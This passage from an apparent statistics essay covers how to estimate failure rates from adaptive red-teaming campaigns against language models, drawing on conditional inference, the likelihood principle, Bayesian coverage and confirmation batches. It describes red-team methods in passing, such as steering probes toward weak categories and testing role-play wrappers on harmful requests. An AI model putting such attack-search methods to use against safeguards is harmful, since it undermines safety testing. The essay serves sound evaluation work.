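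These results are less encouraging for red-teaming, where an adaptive rule directs more prompts to categories that have produced failures, and failure rates are often low. When both rates were 10%, the lowest Lane tried, the conditional intervals were longer in five cases out of six. Lane also excluded trials with an observed rate of 0 or 100%, but a campaign against a well-defended model may often find no failures in a category.

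Lane reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine that had used the play-the-winner rule after an initial block of patients. Among patients who entered REM sleep unusually early, 7 of 12 (58%) improved on fluoxetine and 3 of 17 (18%) on placebo. The conditional estimates are 73% and 10%. They differ from the observed rates because the rule assigned fewer patients to fluoxetine even though fluoxetine did better. For given true rates, trials in which the rule assigns more patients to placebo tend to be those in which placebo patients happened to do well early on, so the conditional estimates lower the placebo rate and raise the fluoxetine rate.

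The conditional 95% intervals were 22% to 88% for fluoxetine and 3% to 41% for placebo, compared with unconditional intervals of 29% to 81% and 0% to 44%. Conditioning therefore lengthened the fluoxetine interval and shortened the placebo one. Among the remaining patients, it changed the estimates much less, from 57% to 62% for fluoxetine and from 56% to 53% for placebo, and shortened both intervals. Lane saw little evidence of a benefit from fluoxetine with either method, and advised simulating the planned design to choose between them.

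### When the design and the outcomes disagree

Marschner (2021), in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Adaptive Experiments*, divides the information in an adaptive experiment into design information and outcome information. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* explains that the likelihood is the product of the design likelihood, which is the probability of the realized design, and the conditional likelihood, which is the probability of the outcomes given that design. Unconditional analysis uses the product, and conditional analysis uses only the conditional likelihood.

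Take the earlier design with 13 pilot probes and 21 more if at least four of them fail. Suppose exactly four pilot probes fail, and then two of the next 21. The overall observed rate is 6/34, or 17.6%, and this is also the unconditional maximum likelihood estimate. The design likelihood is the probability of at least four failures in 13 probes, which rises with *p*. Dividing it out gives the conditional likelihood

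*p*⁶(1 − *p*)²⁸ / P(at least 4 failures in 13 probes),

which is highest at about 8.6%. This is even lower than the rate in the second batch, 2/21 or 9.5%, because the pilot only just reached the threshold. Conditioning on the decision to continue doesn't throw away the whole pilot. It keeps whatever the pilot outcomes add to the fact that at least four probes failed.

If the true rate were 8.6%, a pilot would reach four failures only about 2% of the time. The decision to continue therefore suggests a higher failure rate than the outcomes do. Marschner showed that an unconditional estimate has the most conditional bias in samples where the two disagree in this way. He proposed checking for disagreement with the methods of meta-analysis, treating the design and the outcomes as two studies of the same quantity. If they conflict, conditional inference may be the better choice. *Point estimation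 for adaptive trial designs I* describes a compromise he also proposed, which gives the design likelihood partial weight. In the example, it would produce an estimate between 8.6% and 17.6%.

The check is useful as a warning, but it creates another choice that depends on the data. An evaluator who conditions only after finding a conflict is mixing two methods, and neither method's stated error rate necessarily applies to the combined procedure. Choosing the method before the campaign and reporting the check alongside it would be safer.

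### Batches and unrestricted selection rules

The conditional likelihood in the pilot example requires a known threshold. Human red-teamers rarely follow an exact rule, and they may change what they want to estimate as they go. In *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, Chen and Andrews (2026) ask what an analyst can still do in such cases.

They consider an experiment run in batches. Before each batch, the experimenter uses earlier results to set the probability that a unit goes to each arm or, in red-teaming, that a probe goes to each category. The experimenter then makes the assignments at random with these probabilities. If the batch is large, the observed failure rate in category *k* is approximately normal, with mean equal to the true rate and variance σₖ²/*n*ₖ, where σₖ² is the variance of a single outcome and *n*ₖ is the number of probes. The experimenter may also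 use earlier results to decide when to stop and which quantity to estimate. The only restriction is that these decisions come before the last batch starts.

Under these conditions, the ordinary interval computed from the last batch alone has correct coverage conditional on the stopping time, the assignment probabilities and the chosen target. All the adaptive choices come before the last batch, so that batch is an ordinary randomized sample. The analyst doesn't need to know how anyone made those choices.

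Chen and Andrews then prove that if the rule is unrestricted, no conditionally valid method can use the earlier batches to improve on this. Suppose a method's interval for category A covers less often than stated when the earlier results fall in some set *E*. A red team could then decide to report on A exactly when the results fall in *E*, and on B otherwise. The interval would cover too rarely among campaigns that report on A. A method that is valid for every rule must therefore be valid for every history of earlier results, and once that history is fixed, only the last batch is still random.

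### What a rule based on differences leaves over

To get any information from the earlier batches, the analyst has to know something about the rule. Chen and Andrews propose a condition called location-invariance. It requires the assignment probabilities, the stopping time and the target to stay the same if we add the same constant to every category's observed rate in every batch.

Any rule that uses only the differences between the categories' observed rates meets the condition. Examples are a rule that sends more probes to the category with the highest rate and one that stops when the leading category is five points ahead of the next. A rule that stops after ten failures does not meet it, since raising every rate by ten points would end the campaign sooner. Chen and Andrews show that Thompson sampling meets the condition in their normal model, but the Beta draws in Zhang and colleagues'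 system do not. Suppose category A has had no failures in 4 probes and category B none in 40. The Beta draws average 0.17 for A and 0.02 for B, which favours A. If every probe had failed, they would average 0.83 and 0.98, which favours B, even though the difference between the observed rates is zero in both cases.

When the condition holds, one extra number from the earlier batches is usable. It is a weighted sum of all their observed rates, and apart from a scaling factor it equals

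*L* = Σ (*n*ₖ/σₖ²) × (observed rate in category *k*),

where the sum runs over the earlier batches and the categories. The reason is easiest to see with two observed rates, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, with variances *v*₁ and *v*₂. The covariance between *Z*₁/*v*₁ + *Z*₂/*v*₂ and *Z*₁ − *Z*₂ is *v*₁/*v*₁ − *v*₂/*v*₂ = 0. For independent normal variables, this makes the weighted sum independent of the difference. If every decision depended only on differences, the weighted sum still has its ordinary distribution after we condition on them. Chen and Andrews prove that *L* and the last batch together contain all the information that remains.

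If the outcome variances are equal, *L* is proportional to the total number of failures in the earlier batches. "Stop after ten failures" causes trouble because it bases a decision on that total, which a location-invariant rule would not do.

Chen and Andrews do not describe their result in terms of ancillarity, but it can be read that way. Each category's failure rate can be written as a common level plus a difference from that level. Under a location-invariant rule in their model, the distribution of the observed differences does not depend on the common level. The observed differences are therefore ancillary for the level, and conditioning on them loses no information about it. But the observed differences are not ancillary for the true differences between categories, for which they are the main evidence. Conditioning on them leaves only the last batch for estimating the true differences.

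Suppose the earlier batches sent 400 probes to each of two categories, the last batch sent 100 to each, and the outcome variances are equal. The analyst can use all 1,000 probes to estimate the simple average of the two failure rates. For category A alone, the last batch provides 100 probes, and using *L* as well makes the estimate as precise as one from about 167. The 400 earlier probes of A help only through the average. *L* can therefore improve the estimate of a deployment-weighted rate far more than that of a single category's rate, if the deployment weights resemble the earlier allocation of probes.

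Chen and Andrews simulated experiments with three arms, four batches of 200 units, and equally likely outcomes of −1 and 1. The target was the mean of the arm that did best in the first three batches. They ran the simulations with Thompson sampling, and again with an ε-greedy rule, which gives most of the next batch to the current leader and a small fixed share to each of the others.

| 95% interval | Average length, Thompson | Misses | Average length, ε-greedy | Misses |
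|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last batch only | 0.353 | 4.9% | 0.310 | 5.1% |
| Last batch and *L* | 0.316 | 5.0% | 0.279 | 5.0% |
| Conditional on the sequence of leaders | | | 0.246 | 5.0% |
| All batches, unconditional | 0.203 | 7.1% | 0.203 | 7.0% |

Adding *L* shortens the intervals by about a tenth, as much as a roughly 20% larger sample would. The unconditional interval is much shorter, but it was designed for a target fixed in advance and misses the adaptive target too often. Chen and Andrews also note that this type of interval has a relevant subset. For a target fixed in advance, it has correct overall coverage and is on average less than half as long as the last-batch interval, so an evaluator who doesn't need conditional coverage loses a lot of precision by insisting on it.

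The third row uses exact knowledge of the rule. An ε-greedy rule depends only on which arm was leading after each batch, so the analyst can condition on the sequence of leaders without conditioning on their margins. This doesn't work for Thompson sampling, because its assignment probabilities change continuously with the observed differences and so reveal them. A red team that plans to condition therefore has a reason to make coarse decisions, such as choosing the leading category, rather than fine adjustments. *Post-ADC Inference* (2026) extends the approach to algorithms that choose each measurement based on earlier ones. It conditions on every location measured and on the chosen target. With normal data, the conditional distribution is a normal distribution restricted to data sets that would have led to the same choices.

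All these results rest on the normal approximation, except the validity of the last batch, because exact binomial limits apply to that batch. The approximation is poor for rare failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 probes produces one failure on average and none more than a third of the time.

### Explore, then confirm

The result for unrestricted rules leads to the following procedure. The red team first explores in any way it likes. It then writes down the target, such as the failure rate for a specified distribution of role-play prompts, and the number of prompts in the final batch. Finally, it draws that many fresh prompts at random from the distribution, grades every response, and reports the result from this batch, whatever it is.

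If 300 independent probes produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. One failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and a team that sees one can't validly run another 300 probes and report only the clean batch. A team that tests five categories with 300 probes each, and wants all five limits to hold together with 95% confidence, can use a 99% limit for each, which is about 1.5% if there are no failures.

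Conditioning on the design record means the exploratory data no longer count toward the limit. If a team uses 700 probes for exploration and 300 for confirmation, and the confirmation probes produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. A fixed test with all 1,000 probes in the same category and no failures would have given 0.3%. To reach a limit of 0.1%, the confirmation batch alone needs about 3,000 probes without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05% would pass that test only about 22% of the time.

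The exploration still helps, because the team can use its results to decide how to divide the final batch between categories. In the earlier example, the model fails on 30% of category A, which makes up 1% of use, and on 0.1% of category B, which makes up the rest. If the team splits 300 probes in proportion to use, the standard error of the deployment-weighted rate is about 0.36 percentage points. The best split, about 38 probes to A and 262 to B, reduces it to about 0.21 points. If the team kept sending 90% of its probes to A, the standard error would be about 0.57 points. A team that has concentrated its search on A should therefore usually send most of the final batch to B.

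The limit also depends on the outcomes being independent. Thirty prompts run ten times each are not 300 independent probes of the category. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the repeats add nothing, and observing no failures gives an upper limit of 9.5%. Each probe should start a fresh conversation so that earlier responses can't influence it. If a language model writes the prompts, it must finish writing them before it receives any results from the final batch.

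The tested model and the grader must stay the same too. A developer can repair the model after the exploration, and the final batch then measures the repaired version. But if the developer changes the model during the batch, the result no longer describes a single model, and if the developer changes it afterwards, the result no longer describes the one in use. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the Judge is instructed to fail the Target for revealing non-public details of its identity or confidently making them up. A team that relaxed such an instruction before the final batch would measure a different failure rate from the one it had explored.

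### Conditioning on less than the whole record

When a team knows its selection rule exactly, it can sometimes keep more of the early data. Baas and colleagues give exact tests of whether two success rates are equal when an adaptive rule allocated the patients. For a red team, the two rates could be the failure rates of two categories. If both rates equal an unknown *p*, the probability of every sequence of *n* outcomes with *s* failures contains the same factor, *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Holding *s* fixed cancels that factor and leaves only the probabilities in the allocation rule, which the team knows. Cox compared two Poisson counts in the same way.

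This test follows Fleming's suggestion. It conditions on the total number of failures but not on how many probes went to each category, so it can use the evidence in the allocation. In a computational study of one adaptive rule, Baas and colleagues found that this test had higher power than the unconditional exact test almost everywhere. They also showed that Fisher's ordinary exact test, which ignores the rule, can reject a true hypothesis too often. Wei and colleagues' calculations stopped at about 20 patients, but Baas and colleagues handled 960 on a standard computer.

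Freidling, Zhao and Gao (2024), in *Selective Randomization Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, condition on exactly the information that determined the later design. Their method needs no model of the outcomes, because all the probabilities come from random assignment. A red team could use it to test whether a role-play wrapper makes harmful requests more likely to succeed. In the first stage, the team wraps a random half of the requests in each category. It then picks the category where the wrapper seems to help most. In the second stage, it tests more requests from that category, again wrapping a random half.

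To test whether the wrapper has no effect in that category, the team considers every way the random draws could have assigned the wrapper there. If the wrapper has no effect, each response would have been the same with or without it, so the team can recompute the results for every assignment. It discards assignments that would have led it to choose a different category. The p-value is the probability, among the remaining assignments, of an apparent effect at least as large as the one observed.

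Freidling and colleagues tried the method on data from a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. They drew 2,000 patients for a first stage, selected the age group with the greatest apparent benefit, and drew 200 more patients from that group for a second stage. In one run, the selected group was patients aged 80 or over. In the first stage, 5% of treated patients and 13% of controls in this group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 14% and 16% in the second stage. The p-value was 0.027 when ignoring the selection, 0.314 when using the second stage alone, and 0.048 with the selective test. Over repeated runs that selected this age group, the selective test rejected the hypothesis of no effect at the 10% level 56.6% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the second stage alone.

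The team must know the assignment probabilities, and the recorded choice must capture everything about the earlier assignments that influenced the later design. A tester who adjusts the second-stage prompts based on the first-stage transcripts would break the second condition. Freidling and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever recruits for the next stage should learn nothing about the earlier assignments beyond the summary used to make the choice.

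Unlike the test, their confidence intervals assume a continuous outcome and an effect that is the same for everyone in the group, so they do not give a range for a failure rate. The intervals can also split into separate pieces when the final choice of hypothesis uses all the data. Keeping some units out of every selection decision reduces this problem.

The gain over using only the second stage also depends on how coarse the choice was. When the choice is one of four age groups, many other first-stage assignments would have led to the same choice. If the experimenters had instead used the first stage to set an exact cut-off on a continuous scale, perhaps only the actual assignment would have produced that cut-off. The selective test would then be the same as a test on the second stage alone.

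## Likelihood and Bayesian analysis: when the selection rule drops out

An evaluator who conditions on the design record gets valid intervals but gives up much of the exploratory data. Likelihood and Bayesian methods use every probe, and in many campaigns they do not require knowing the selection rule. However, they do not guarantee coverage at every true failure rate.

### Why the selection terms cancel

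Before each probe, the tester has a history *h* of earlier prompts and outcomes. The selection rule picks category *k* with some probability π(*k* | *h*), which is 0 or 1 if the rule is deterministic. The response is then a failure with probability *p*ₖ, independently of earlier responses. Multiplying over all the probes gives the probability of the whole campaign,

∏ₜ π(*k*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × ∏ₖ *p*ₖ^*f*ₖ (1 − *p*ₖ)^*s*ₖ,

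where category *k* produced *f*ₖ failures and *s*ₖ safe responses. Each decision to stop or continue adds another factor like π.

The first product may depend on the outcomes in a complicated way, but it contains no failure rate, so it is a constant that cancels when we compare the likelihoods of different failure rates on the same data. The second product is the likelihood the tester would have had if they had fixed the numbers of probes in advance. In the eight-probe campaign, category A had three failures in six probes and category B had none in two, so the likelihood is *p*_A³(1 − *p*_A)³(1 − *p*_B)², whatever selection rule the tester followed.

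This is consistent with the earlier finding that the design record can hold most of the information about a failure rate. In the two-probe campaign, the record A, A has probability *p*, which depends on the failure rate only because the record reveals that the first response was a failure. Once the first response is in the history, the choice of the second category adds no further information about the rate.

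The cancellation requires π to depend only on recorded history and on random draws with known probabilities. *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) describes a stopping rule that violates this condition, though it seems to meet it. An experimenter observes successes and failures, with a success probability of either 0.49 or 0.51. Observations arrive about once a second if the probability is 0.49 and about once an hour if it is 0.51. The experimenter stops at the first arrival after one minute. If there are 60 observations, the probability is almost certainly 0.49, regardless of how many were successes. The solution is to record the arrival times and treat them as data. A red team with one hour for testing has the same problem if better-guarded models respond more slowly.

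The selection rule drops out of the likelihood but still affects the sampling distribution, because it determines how often each possible data set occurs. It therefore affects bias, coverage and p-values. In the two-probe campaign, for example, the maximum likelihood estimate for category A is still the observed failure rate, but it averages 0.12 when the true rate is 0.2.

### Three failures in twelve probes

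Suppose 12 probes from one category produce three failures, with the third failure on the last probe. The evaluator tests whether the failure rate is one half, against the alternative that it is lower. Berger and Wolpert use the same numbers to show how the p-value depends on the tester's plan.

| | 12 probes planned | Stop at the third failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 220 *p*³(1 − *p*)⁹ | 55 *p*³(1 − *p*)⁹ |
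| Results at least as favourable to a low rate | At most three failures in 12 | Third failure on probe 12 or later |
| One-sided p-value | 299/4096 = 0.073 | 67/2048 = 0.033 |
| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | 52.7% | 47.0% |

Three failures among 12 probes can occur in 220 orders if the evaluator fixed the number of probes in advance, but in only 55 if the evaluator stopped at the third failure, because that failure must then come last. Neither count depends on the failure rate *p*, so the two likelihoods are proportional and give the same ratio between any two values of *p*. Yet at the 5% level, the evaluator rejects a rate of one half only under the second plan.

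Berger and Wolpert find this dependence on plans hard to defend. They imagine a scientist with 100 observations whose average is two standard errors from zero. This result is significant at the 5% level if the scientist meant to stop at 100. If the scientist would have collected another 100 after a non-significant result, the cut-off rises to 2.18 standard errors, and the same data are no longer significant. If collecting a third batch would depend on a grant renewal, a statistician analyzing the data may have to wait for the funding decision before interpreting them.

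There is a good reason for the adjustment, however. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the average is some fixed number of standard errors from zero will eventually succeed, even if the true mean is zero. If that number is larger than 1.96, the usual 95% interval always excludes zero, so its coverage is zero when the true mean is zero. Berger and Wolpert accept this calculation but deny that the experimenter has misled anyone who reasons from the likelihood. A reader who suspects that the mean is exactly zero should give that possibility some prior probability. In one of their examples, 10,000 observations have an average three standard errors from zero. With even prior odds on a mean of exactly zero, the probability that it is zero rises to about 78%. This approach protects only readers who thought of the right special value beforehand, not those who used a smooth prior by default.

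### Birnbaum's theorem

According to the likelihood principle, two results with proportional likelihoods for the same unknown quantity provide the same evidence about it. If so, 0.073 and 0.033 cannot both measure the evidence in the twelve probes. Birnbaum derived this principle from two others that most statisticians found much easier to accept, and the twelve probes are enough to show how.

Suppose the tester tosses a fair coin, then sends 12 probes after heads or stops at the third failure after tails. Two possible results are heads with three failures in 12 probes, and tails with the third failure on probe 12. If we know that one of these happened but not which, the probability of heads is 220/275, or 80%, whatever the failure rate. Knowing which one happened therefore adds no information about the failure rate. A summary that merges the two results is sufficient, so by the sufficiency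 principle they provide the same evidence.

By the conditionality principle, the heads result provides the same evidence as three failures in 12 from a tester who planned 12 probes and never tossed a coin. Likewise, the tails result provides the same evidence as three failures in 12 from a tester who always meant to stop at the third failure. The two testers who tossed no coin therefore have the same evidence.

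A related argument uses only average error. The unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 3/12 = 25% if the tester planned 12 probes, and 2/11 = 18.2% if the tester planned to stop at the third failure. Suppose the coin chose the plan and the evaluator reports the matching estimate. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, the evaluator would have a smaller average squared error by reporting 23.6% under either plan, which is the average of the two estimates weighted 80% and 20%. Berger and Wolpert use this kind of argument against letting the stopping rule affect an estimate. However, the new estimate is unbiased only on average over the coin, so it will not satisfy someone who wants an unbiased estimate under each plan.

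### Objections and replies

Durbin (1970) questioned the conditionality principle in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*. He argued that if evidence depends only on the minimal sufficient statistic, it is reasonable to condition only on features of that statistic. The minimal sufficient statistic merges the two results, so it does not show how the coin landed. Under Durbin's restriction, an evaluator therefore cannot condition on the coin in this case, and Birnbaum's proof fails. Cox's definition of an ancillary statistic contains the same restriction.

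Berger and Wolpert reply that the restriction makes the analysis depend on an experiment nobody performed. Suppose the coin lands heads and the tester finds three failures in 12 probes. If tails would have meant stopping at the third failure, Durbin's restriction rules out conditioning on the coin. But if tails would have meant stopping at the fourth failure, no tails result has a likelihood proportional to the observed one, so the evaluator may condition on heads and report 0.073. It is hard to see why the unused plan should matter.

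Mayo (2013), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, rejected the proof itself. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of sufficiency. The p-value for the whole coin-toss experiment, averaged over both plans, is 0.053 for either result. In Mayo's version, the sufficiency principle requires only that this calculation give the same answer for both. The evaluator can then set 0.053 aside, condition on the coin, and report 0.073 or 0.033 without contradiction. Peña and Berger answer that Birnbaum's sufficiency principle applies to the evaluator's final conclusion, so an evaluator who draws different conclusions from the two results violates it.

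Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, similarly argued that Birnbaum's conditionality principle equates the evidence from two situations, whereas Mayo's version requires replacing one analysis with another. He agreed that the likelihood principle does not follow from Mayo's versions but maintained that it does follow from Birnbaum's.

Evans had raised a different objection in 2013, which Peña and Berger also discuss. He treated each principle as a list of pairs of results that count as equivalent. Neither list pairs the results of the two testers who tossed no coin. Only a chain of equivalences connects them, and Evans thought such chains need their own justification. His example has two ancillary statistics. For one of the unknown parameter's two possible values, the estimate is right half the time given the first ancillary and a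 third of the time given the second. A chain nevertheless makes the two conditional analyses equivalent.

Peña and Berger reply that if each result supports a single conclusion, two results equivalent to a third must be equivalent to each other. That seems right. Like Basu's die, Evans's example is better evidence against conditioning on an arbitrarily chosen ancillary than against chaining equivalences. In a later comment, Evans (2014) accepted Mayo's reasoning but doubted that it fully refuted the theorem. He added that Bayesians with a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) get a form of the likelihood principle directly from the rules of conditional probability.

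The proof is therefore valid, but an evaluator can still reject one of its premises as a universal rule. Dawid considered that option logically sound, though he thought it "reeks of adhockery". He also suggested that the irrelevance of stopping rules might survive weaker premises. Berger and Wolpert say the likelihood principle in its simple form does not apply when a law or contract makes a procedure's error rate the quantity of interest. A regulator who wants at most 5% of unacceptable models to pass a test has to know when testers will stop, even if the stopping rule does not affect the evidence about any one model.

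### Basu and the broken machine

Basu also argued for the likelihood principle from sufficiency and conditionality, and concluded that the sampling plan is irrelevant once the data have been observed (Kadane, 2011, *Basu's Work on Likelihood and Information*). Casella and Gopal (2011), in *Basu's Work on Randomization and Data Analysis*, describe an example from Basu's 1978 paper on randomization.

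A machine makes 100 units in a day. If it breaks down, every later unit is defective. An inspector tests four units and finds that numbers 17 and 24 work but numbers 40 and 73 are defective. The first defective unit must be one of numbers 25 to 40, so the day's total of defective units is between 61 and 76. All 16 of these totals make the observed results equally probable. This is true whether the inspector chose the four units at random, by a stratified plan or by hand.

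Basu pointed out that the inspector would do better to choose each unit based on the earlier results. By always testing the unit in the middle of the remaining range, the inspector can reduce the 101 possible totals to at most seven with four tests and find the exact total with seven. If all totals are equally likely beforehand, a random sample of four units leaves 33 possibilities on average. A red team could search in the same way if a model's safeguards always failed once a conversation passed some unknown length.

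According to Casella and Gopal, Basu still accepted some role for randomization in choosing a survey sample. One reason, Berger and Wolpert suggest, is that randomization helps convince outsiders that nobody introduced a systematic bias. A developer who publishes a failure rate needs to convince people who never saw the testing, so this benefit is substantial even if the selection probabilities don't enter the calculation.

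### Prompts that nobody has tested

The inspector learns about untested units because one breakdown determines the state of all of them. Without such a link, the likelihood gives no information about untested units. Many statisticians consider this a serious objection to relying on the likelihood alone.

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 10,000 prompts and runs the model without randomness, so each prompt either always fails or never does. The evaluator draws 300 prompts at random and observes no failures. The unknown is now the full list of 10,000 results. Every list in which those 300 prompts are safe gives the data the same probability, which is the chance of drawing those 300 prompts. The likelihood is therefore flat across these lists, as Berger and Wolpert show for surveys in general. A pool in which the other 9,700 prompts all fail has the same likelihood as a pool with no failures.

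The random draw itself does provide a bound. If 100 prompts in the pool fail, a random sample of 300 will miss all of them only 4.7% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. Berger and Wolpert mention Rao's proposal to get a similar result from a likelihood by discarding the record of which prompts the evaluator drew. They object that this throws away known information without making the problem simpler.

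Their solution is to model the pool. If the evaluator treats the prompts as interchangeable, with a common unknown failure rate, the 300 safe responses count as evidence about the other 9,700, and the upper limit is again about 1%. Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, describes estimating a population average as predicting the values outside the sample. On this view, the inference depends on the prediction model, not the selection probabilities. Randomization still makes it easier to believe that the tested prompts resemble the others.

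An adaptive red team has less reason to assume that its prompts represent their category, because it chose prompts that seemed likely to cause failures. Suppose half of the role-play prompts mention weapons and cause failures 50% of the time, while the other half cause failures 10% of the time, so the category failure rate is 30%. If the tester notices this and uses prompts about weapons for 90% of the probes, the observed rate will be about 46%. An analyst who assumes a single failure rate for the category will get a likelihood that peaks near 46%. The selection terms still cancel, but the model is wrong because it ignores the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The analyst needs to estimate a separate rate for each kind and then weight the rates by how common each kind is in the category. In general, the model has to include every feature of the prompts that both guided the search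 and affects failure.

### What a Bayesian analysis guarantees

A Bayesian multiplies a prior distribution for the failure rates by the likelihood, then rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior distribution. If the selection terms cancel from the likelihood, they cancel from the posterior too. The evaluator can then stop at any time for any recorded reason and use the same formula.

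Bayesian analysis has its own long-run guarantee. Suppose each model's failure rate is drawn from the prior, and the statistical model for the responses is correct. Then among all campaigns in which the evaluator assigns a claim 95% posterior probability, the claim is true 95% of the time. Berger and Wolpert describe Bayesian accuracy as being correct on average over the long run if the prior assumptions are correct. Unlike coverage, this guarantee does not extend to each failure rate separately.

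For example, suppose a tester uses a uniform prior, under which all failure rates are equally probable, and hopes to report a 95% upper limit below 5%. Either 58 probes with no failures or 92 probes with one failure will achieve this. The tester sends 58 probes, and if exactly one of those fails, sends another 34. If the true failure rate is 5%, the tester reports a limit below it 7.8% of the time, so coverage is 92.2%. Coverage averaged over the uniform prior is exactly 95%.

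With an unlimited budget, the tester could continue until the limit fell below 5%. At a true rate of exactly 5%, this is certain to happen eventually, so coverage at that rate would be zero. The Bayesian can reply that very few models have a rate so close to the threshold, which is reasonable if the prior describes the models that developers actually submit. But developers who aim for a 5% standard may well produce models that cluster around it, and a uniform prior does not reflect this.

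The choice of what to test can also be informative. A tester who begins with role-play prompts may already suspect a weakness there. Berger and Wolpert would treat that choice as evidence separate from the evidence in the responses.

### Models that link prompts

A hierarchical model links categories by treating their failure rates as draws from a common distribution, so results in one category affect the estimates for others. The strength of this link can affect the estimates more than the data do. If the evaluator uses a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution for the failure rates, the posterior mean for a category with *f* failures in *n* probes is (*f* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The table applies this formula to the eight-probe campaign with two distributions, both with a mean of 5%.

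| Category | Observed rate | Strong link, Beta(1, 19) | Weak link, Beta(0.1, 1.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, three failures in six | 50% | 15% | 39% |
| B, no failures in two | 0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

A full hierarchical analysis estimates the strength of the link from the data, but it needs many categories to do so well. With two categories, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior, and even the twelve risk categories in Zhang and colleagues' system would leave a lot of uncertainty.

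Hierarchical models can reduce the exaggeration that comes from reporting the worst category. In the earlier example of ten categories, each with a true rate of 5% and 20 probes, a Beta(2, 38) prior lowers the average estimate for the worst-looking category from about 13% to about 7.8%. The estimate is still too high because the model allows for differences between categories that do not exist here.

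Some adaptive benchmarks for language models use item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It makes it possible to compare students who answered different questions. In a simple version for red-teaming, the probability that a model fails on prompt *j* is

1/(1 + exp(*b*ⱼ − θ)),

where θ measures how vulnerable the model is and *b*ⱼ how weak the prompt is as an attack. The evaluator usually estimates each *b*ⱼ from the responses of other models. An adaptive test then selects prompts with *b*ⱼ close to the current estimate of θ, since prompts that fail about half the time give the most information about it. The selection terms cancel here as well, so the test can estimate θ from relatively few probes.

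A developer is usually interested in prompts that fail much less often. When *b*ⱼ is 6 above θ, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.25%. If the true curve were slightly flatter, with the difference multiplied by 0.8, the probability would be 0.82%, more than three times as high. Probes that fail about half the time provide almost no evidence about which curve is right. The formula can also be wrong for a particular model. If a developer has trained a model to refuse a set of published attack prompts, those prompts will be much weaker against it than against the models used to estimate *b*ⱼ. The evaluator would then underestimate how vulnerable the model is to new attacks.

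### A clean result, and a campaign as one trial

For very rare failures, even a correct likelihood may provide little evidence. Kaur calculated in July 2026 that 520 prompts with no failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.77 for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%. An evaluator who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of 44%, or 61% if one of the 520 prompts had produced a failure. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, however, 520 safe responses would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%, which is useful evidence of safety.

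Kaur bases the required evidence on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even. Release is then the better choice only if the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.01 or less. If no failures occur, reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts when the unsafe and safe failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 9,204 when they are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 when they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

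The factorization implies that the ratio would still be 0.77 if the tester had planned to stop at the first failure, or had moved between categories before completing 520 probes in this one. This requires every prompt to come from the same distribution. For adaptive campaigns, Kaur replaces the failure rate per prompt with the probability that a whole campaign finds a failure. If this probability is *q*₁ for an unsafe model and *q*₀ for an acceptable one, a campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

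In Kaur's illustrations, a campaign with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.11 when it finds nothing. With fixed prompts, about 4,400 safe responses would give the same ratio when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.85, the ratio is only 0.67, because the campaign succeeds almost as often against acceptable models as against unacceptable ones. To estimate *q*₁, the evaluator has to run the same procedure on a reference model with a known weakness. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

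Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because its probes are neither independent nor identically distributed. Dependence alone is not a sufficient reason, because when the categories have fixed failure rates, the likelihood has the same form even if every choice of category depends on earlier outcomes. The lack of a common distribution is a stronger reason. An expert who rewrites each prompt after reading the last response does not draw repeatedly from one distribution, so there is no common failure rate to estimate. One could in principle write a likelihood for such a campaign, but it would require the probability of failure for each new prompt under both hypotheses, and nobody knows these probabilities. Treating the campaign as one trial avoids the need for them, but it ignores everything in the transcript except the final result.

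With fixed prompts, the number of safe responses needed for a given amount of evidence grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the failure rate, so a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many prompts. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive search can do better when failures are very rare, and regards this as the most important question for these results. Basu's inspector needed only seven tests for 100 units, but only because a single breakdown point determined which units were defective. A red team could hope for similar savings only if a model's rare failures also follow a pattern that earlier responses help to reveal.

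## Weighting, martingales and confidence sequences

Likelihood methods ignore the selection rule, and last-batch inference discards the data that the rule shaped. Two other approaches use the rule, and neither needs an ancillary statistic. If every choice of prompt is partly random and the tester logs the probabilities, dividing each result by the probability of choosing its prompt removes the bias that adaptive selection causes. If the probabilities are unknown, a weaker guarantee still holds because the tester chooses each prompt before seeing the response.

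### Dividing by the chance of selection

Suppose the tester in the two-probe campaign randomizes the second step. The first probe still goes to category A, whose failure rate is 0.2. The second goes to A with probability 0.9 after a failure and 0.1 after a safe response, and otherwise to B. Let *e* be whichever of these probabilities applied. The tester scores the second step as 1/*e* if the probe went to A and produced a failure, and as 0 otherwise.

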